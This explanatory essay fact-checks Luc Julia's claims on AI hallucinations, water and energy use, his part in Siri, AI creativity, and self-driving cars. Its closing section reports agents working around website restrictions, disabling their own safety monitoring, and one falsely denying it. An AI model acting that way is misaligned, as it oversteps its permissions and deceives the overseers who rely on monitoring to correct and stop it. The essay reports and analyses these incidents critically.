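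NewsGuard's figures did get worse, which may be what Julia had in mind. The ten chatbots it tested repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same year, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. They had also gained web search and sometimes drew their answers from unreliable sites. The deterioration is real, but it comes from the sources the chatbots use and from their answering every prompt, so it is not evidence that training on machine-written text has made the models worse.

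His remedy is to specialise, and he said that developers can reach 99% relevance by using data they trust. He named two methods, fine-tuning and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples. RAG searches a chosen collection of documents, then gives the model the passages it finds along with the question.

Legal research tools are a good test of the second method because their publishers own large, carefully edited databases. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, depending on the product. GPT-4, which had no access to those databases, hallucinated on 43%. So Julia is right that trusted documents help. A narrow system may well reach 99% on a narrow set of questions, but good data alone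 did not bring these tools close to that. They sometimes retrieved the wrong case, or retrieved the right one and described it incorrectly.

### Water and electricity

According to the notes, 10 to 30 ChatGPT requests also use 1.5 litres of water, or 50 to 150 millilitres per request, because data centres evaporate water to cool their machines.

The best-known estimate is lower than Julia's. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, calculated that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used half a litre of water for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length answers, or 10 to 50 millilitres each. Julia's figure looks like the same estimate with a larger volume of water, though the notes do not give his source.

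Companies' own figures for water use from 2025 vary enormously. Google reported 0.26 millilitres for a typical text request to Gemini. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave about 0.32 millilitres for an average ChatGPT query but did not explain the number. The French developer Mistral reported 45 millilitres for an answer of about a page. Much of the gap comes from what each company counted. Google left out the water that power stations use to generate the electricity, whereas Mistral's study covered a much longer chain of suppliers.

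Julia's lowest figure is close to Mistral's, and his highest is nearly 600 times Google's. His range is hard to defend as a statement about ChatGPT in particular, since the only figure OpenAI had given, Altman's, was far below it. But Altman did not explain his number, so it is a weak basis for calling Julia wrong by a factor of hundreds. The companies could settle the matter by publishing comparable measurements.

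He also said that Google, presumably meaning an ordinary web search, uses 10 to 1,000 times fewer resources than general-purpose generative AI. The factor of ten was a common estimate in 2023, when analysts put a ChatGPT request at about 3 watt-hours and used Google's own 2009 figure of 0.3 for a search. Altman's 2025 figure for a ChatGPT request was 0.34 watt-hours, which would make the two almost equal. A search in 2025 may well have needed less energy than one in 2009, and long reasoning or video generation needs far more than a short chat. For an ordinary question, though, even a factor of ten was doubtful by the time Julia cited it.

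### His part in Siri

The dispute over Julia's CV is mostly about what "Siri" refers to. The Sénat called him Siri's designer, and Public Sénat called him its inventor. His speaker biography on the website of Infoshare, a Polish technology conference, calls him "co-creator of Siri" and says he "directed Siri at Apple".

In the 1990s Julia and Adam Cheyer worked together at SRI International on programs that people could operate by speech. Several of SRI's patents from this work, granted in the United States in 2003 and 2004, list Julia, Cheyer, Christine Halverson and Dimitris Voutsas among the inventors. The patents describe a system that resembles Siri. It takes a spoken request, interprets it, turns it into a query to a remote database, asks a follow-up question if the request is unclear, and returns the result.

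From 2003 SRI led CALO, a large project to build an assistant that learns, funded by the American military's research agency. In 2007 Cheyer, Dag Kittlaus and Tom Gruber founded the company Siri to turn such research into a product people could use. Julia has said he was not part of that company. Siri released an iPhone app in February 2010. Apple bought the company two months later and built the assistant into the iPhone 4S in October 2011. Julia joined Apple around that time and left for Samsung in 2012.

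Julia therefore helped invent a forerunner of Siri and later held a senior post on the finished product, but he was absent while the founders designed, built and sold it. Calling him "the inventor of Siri" is wrong. "Co-creator" is defensible if Siri means a line of research that began at SRI in the 1990s, but misleading if it means the app or the company, as most people would assume. "Directed Siri at Apple" describes about a year's work, around or after the launch. This does not show that Julia wrote the Senate's description of him, and the committee could have asked for a more exact one.

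The biography also says that Julia, while at SRI, was involved in creating Nuance Communications, "now the world leader in speech recognition". SRI did spin off a speech company of that name in the 1990s, but a larger competitor, ScanSoft, bought it in 2005 and took its name. Most of the later Nuance grew out of ScanSoft. As with Siri, the biography links Julia's early research to a famous product name and leaves out the people who came in between.

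## The second book and the record of his predictions, 2025 to 2026

Julia's second book on the subject came out on 7 May 2025, six weeks before the Senate hearing, so it predates that summer's criticism. CDI's *IA génératives, pas créatives* (2025), a bookseller's record, names Le Cherche Midi as the publisher. The full French title means "Generative AIs, not creative ones: artificial intelligence (still) doesn't exist". Outgoing's *Luc Julia présente son essai « IA génératives, pas créatives »* (2025) lists a promotional event with Julia at the bookshop Le Divan on 17 May.

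The English version came out after the dispute. Wiley published it in March 2026 as *The AI Illusion*, with the subtitle "Why Machines Aren't Creative". Audible's listing for the audiobook gives the copyright as Le Cherche Midi, 2025. The 2019 book was mostly about the word "intelligence", while this one is about creation and goes through seven myths about generative AI.

El Khoury (2026) reviewed the book for language teachers in *5 Takeaways from The AI Illusion*. By her account, Julia argues that chatbots recombine human text, that they model language without understanding it, and that present methods won't produce AGI however much data and computing power developers add. On hallucinations, he writes that a model "has no concept of truth" and that "saying 'I don't know' loses points". Julia may have updated the text for Wiley, since OpenAI gave the second explanation in September 2025,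 four months after the French edition, but this is only a guess because other researchers had made the point earlier.

He goes too far when he adds that a model has no internal mechanism for telling true statements from false ones. Models have an internal signal for this, though it is imperfect. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed models their own answers and asked how likely each was to be true. The larger models gave fairly reliable estimates. The OpenAI comparison of two small models also supports the existence of such a signal. If the model that declined 52% of the questions had done so at random, it should have got roughly 12% right, about half the other model's 24%. It got 22%, so it was mostly declining questions it would have got wrong.

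### What he kept after the dispute

Julia left Renault between the hearing and the spring of 2026. The Sénat still called him its scientific director in June 2025. The publisher's text on heise shop's page for *The AI Illusion*, an e-book dated 16 March 2026, describes him as chief scientific officer in one paragraph but says he "served as" such in another. Infoshare used the past tense for his Renault role when describing his 20 May talk in Poland, as did El Khoury in July, although Thinkers50 still lists him in the post. None of these sources explains why he left, so it would be wrong to assume that the dispute was the cause.

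His message hardly changed. The Polish talk was called "Gen AI: Myths and Reality", almost exactly the title of his 2024 keynote. In August 2026 he told the podcast 31C (2026) that "there is no such thing as AI", only many narrow tools, and compared AI to a calculator. The title of AgoraVox's November video interview, *Dr Luc Julia : "Elon Musk ment depuis 2014"* (2026), quotes him as saying Musk has lied since 2014 but does not specify about what.

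Published accounts of these appearances mention no correction of his earlier claims. In the Paris lecture of December 2025, he repeated his argument about the word "intelligence" and gave the water and error figures discussed above. The 64% accuracy figure is missing from the listener's notes, but he may have replaced it with a newer number. The clearest improvement is in how his role in Siri is described. 31C's introduction says he helped build the technology behind Siri in 1997 and later ran Siri at Apple, which separates the two periods better than "inventor of Siri" did. Wiley's author note still calls him a co-creator.

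In December, according to Franklin Paris, Julia also recommended using specialised models and hybrid systems that combine statistics with the older logical methods.

### "It doesn't create, it generates"

The notes of the December lecture give Julia's claim about creativity as "L'IA ne crée pas, elle génère" (AI doesn't create, it generates), and add that people create through the prompt. In its description of the book, Wiley writes that generative AI "recombines existing data in response to prompts". The claim goes back to 2019, when Julia wrote that the machines of the time "don't invent anything new".

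Mathematics is a good place to test this, because a proof is either valid or not, and mathematicians know which problems are unsolved. One such problem was how fast a computer can multiply two square matrices, which are tables of numbers. The school method needs about n³ multiplications for tables with n rows. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to larger tables lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Decades of further work lowered it to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the limit to be 2.

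The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the AI-generated proof that OpenAI released on 24 November 2026. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers re-proved it. The November paper proved that no method can do better. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying tables with 10,000 rows takes a trillion steps (10,000³) with the school method, about 3 billion with an exponent of 2.37, and 1 billion with an exponent of 9/4.

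A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, also appeared in November 2026. The hypothesis was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the function ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex numbers, equals zero only at points whose real part is ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The positions of these points determine how far the prime numbers deviate from their average spacing.

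Neither proof was in the training data, since neither existed. For matrices, the data would have pointed to the wrong answer, because so many experts expected 2. Julia's claim is therefore false if creating means producing something nobody had produced before, which is close to his own definition of intelligence.

The proofs do recombine existing mathematics, as he could point out, but so do human proofs, which consist of known kinds of logical step. The difficulty is finding the right combination. If a mathematician could choose between 50 moves at each step of a 100-step proof, there would be 50¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁷⁰, possible sequences, nearly all of them useless. Calling the successful one a recombination is true but doesn't explain how anyone found it. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden counts unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas as one of three kinds of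 creativity. The other two are exploring the possibilities of an existing style of thought and changing its rules.

Julia could keep his claim by accepting only the last of these. People posed the two problems and built the mathematics in which they are stated. Mathematicians may take years to decide whether the new proofs change how they think. But this standard would also exclude most working scientists and artists, who rarely change the rules of their field.

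Julia himself suggests that the creator is whoever writes the prompt. The lecture notes give the *Mona Lisa* as his example, but it weakens his argument. Most historians believe that Francesco del Giocondo, a Florentine silk merchant, commissioned the portrait of his wife from Leonardo da Vinci, and nobody credits the merchant with painting it. Similarly, asking for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't supply any part of the proof.

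The United States Copyright Office took a similar view in January 2025, when it concluded that prompts alone don't give users enough control over a system's output to count as its authors. Julia told his Paris audience that what we generate with AI belongs to us. A company's terms of use may well give users ownership of the output, but that doesn't guarantee them a copyright they can enforce against others. His description is much more accurate when a person makes dozens of versions, picks one and reworks it.

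A third definition of creation would require intention or experience. This may be what Julia has in mind when he says that machines don't think. Under this definition, no proof or picture a machine produced could refute the claim. For the same reason, the claim wouldn't help an illustrator or a mathematician judge whether a machine can do their work.

Better evidence supports a weaker claim, that present systems are often unoriginal. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. However, two of Anthropic's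 Claude models analysed a data center as well as a contractor would.

These findings are compatible with the mathematical results. A system working on a proof can try many approaches and discard those that fail a check, whereas no program can check whether a research report contains an interesting idea. Part of the matrix result was also checked in Lean, a proof-checking language that accepts a step only if it follows by fixed logical rules. Combining a statistical model with a logical checker resembles the hybrid approach Julia recommended in December 2025. He was right about where AI could become more reliable, and this makes the claim that AI "cannot create" harder to defend.

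### The car that would never exist

On 25 January 2019 Colombain put Julia's prediction about cars in a headline, "la voiture autonome n'existera jamais" (the autonomous car will never exist). Whether Julia was right depends on how "autonomous" is defined.

SAE International, an engineering association, defines the usual levels of driving automation. At level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road constantly. At level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. A level 4 car needs no human at the wheel because it can stop safely on its own if something goes wrong. It works only within set limits, such as one city, certain roads or good weather. A level 5 car has no such limits and can drive everywhere a person could.

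If Julia meant that no car would ever carry passengers without a driver, he was wrong. Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent, had already tested cars in Arizona with nobody at the wheel in 2017, and opened a driverless taxi service to the public there in 2020. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. The Chinese company Baidu reported a peak of more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025.

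Julia probably meant level 5. In the book, Julia and Khayat call a car "fully autonomous" only at that level, and they mention the Waymo cars that were then collecting data around Palo Alto. The headline left out this qualification, which makes the prediction sound much bolder. The book is also less definite than the prediction that such cars will never exist. It describes cars that drive without any intervention as something engineers are "not quite there yet" on, which suggests they could eventually be built.

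No level 5 car existed in December 2026, so the narrower prediction still stands. Julia based it on his view that a car lacks the intelligence to react to situations it was not programmed for. His example was the Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. He explained that the system had treated a cyclist at that spot as too improbable. American accident investigators published a fuller account in late 2019. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of her movement and could no longer predict her path. Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians outside a crossing.

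This supports Julia's point that unforeseen cases are dangerous. It also shows that engineers can design for a case such as jaywalking once they know the system doesn't account for it, but the next surprise will be something else. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put traffic lights out across much of San Francisco, which made driving difficult for people too. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but unlike human drivers, they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm this. So many cars asked at once that the answers came late, and cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

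Even so, a list of surprises can't show that level 5 is impossible, since by definition a level 5 car has to manage only what a human driver could reasonably manage. Early evidence favours Julia's other prediction, that autonomous cars would cause far fewer accidents than people. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared its record over 56.7 million driverless miles with that of human drivers in the same areas and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. Waymo was studying its own cars in places it chose, so the results don't show how they would do on an icy mountain road.

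The difference between the two levels may come to matter less to passengers. A taxi company can keep adding cities until its cars cover most of the trips people take, without ever building a level 5 car. Europe was well behind in deploying such services. Matagne (2026), in a paper that France's planning commission published, writes that commercial services had started in a few European cities but relied entirely on Chinese or American technology. The French deputy Philippe Juvin, in a written question to the government titled *Souveraineté industrielle européenne et avenir du véhicule autonome*, also contrasts Europe's lag with the large robotaxi fleets in the United States and China.

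Renault put driverless vehicles on the road while Julia was its scientific director. During the 2024 French Open, it and the Chinese company WeRide tested self-driving shuttles that took tennis fans from a car park to the stadium (Renault Group, 2024). The carmakers' association CCFA (2026) reports that the two companies are working on a level 4 minibus, while Renault is keeping private cars at level 2 or slightly above for now. The minibus, if it works as planned, will be autonomous in the sense that most passengers care about. Julia's comments on cars in *AI in service of mobility*, a Politique Internationale interview from his Renault years, are about braking systems and assistants that help a driver, which fits what Renault sells to private buyers.

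### A hammer that takes many steps

Julia's third claim is that people stay in charge because AI is a tool. According to the notes of his December 2025 lecture, he compared AI to a hammer, which is better than we are at its job, "mais c'est nous qui décidons" (but we are the ones who decide). In 2019, he and Khayat had claimed more specifically that a robot with a specific task "cannot create another task on its own".

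AI agents have made the second sentence less convincing. These are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. A person sets the goal and the agent works out the steps. If it meets an obstacle, the agent may set itself the task of getting past it. For example, an agent asked to collect figures from a website may try to get around a login page, although nobody asked it to do that.

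In October 2026 two leading developers disclosed behaviour of this kind. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the company's model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) described two cases in which OpenAI's agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the cause could be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

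Julia could reasonably reply that these incidents do not resemble a film about rebellious robots. People built the agents, chose their training, connected them to the internet and gave them work to do. People could also disconnect them, and Anthropic did suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The company judged the impact of the incidents minimal.

The reply is correct about who is responsible, but someone can be responsible for an action without having decided on it. A dog's owner, for example, may have to pay when the dog bites a visitor. Similarly, a developer who releases an agent is responsible for what it does, but may learn of a particular action only weeks later from a log. With a hammer, the person responsible also decides, because it strikes only where somebody swings it. The monitoring cases are more troubling because developers depend on monitoring to find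 out what an agent has done and to decide whether to stop it.

The difference matters for regulation because an agent can do harm even when its user asked for something ordinary. Julia often concentrates on users when he talks about acceptable and unacceptable uses, which would make sense if AI were like a hammer. But an agent's maker also has to test how it behaves when it meets a restriction, limit what it can reach, and prevent it from controlling its own monitoring. Julia's first book is compatible with this view. In it, he and Khayat blamed the designers of Microsoft's chatbot Tay for its failings and called for strict guidelines before the public could use such a system.
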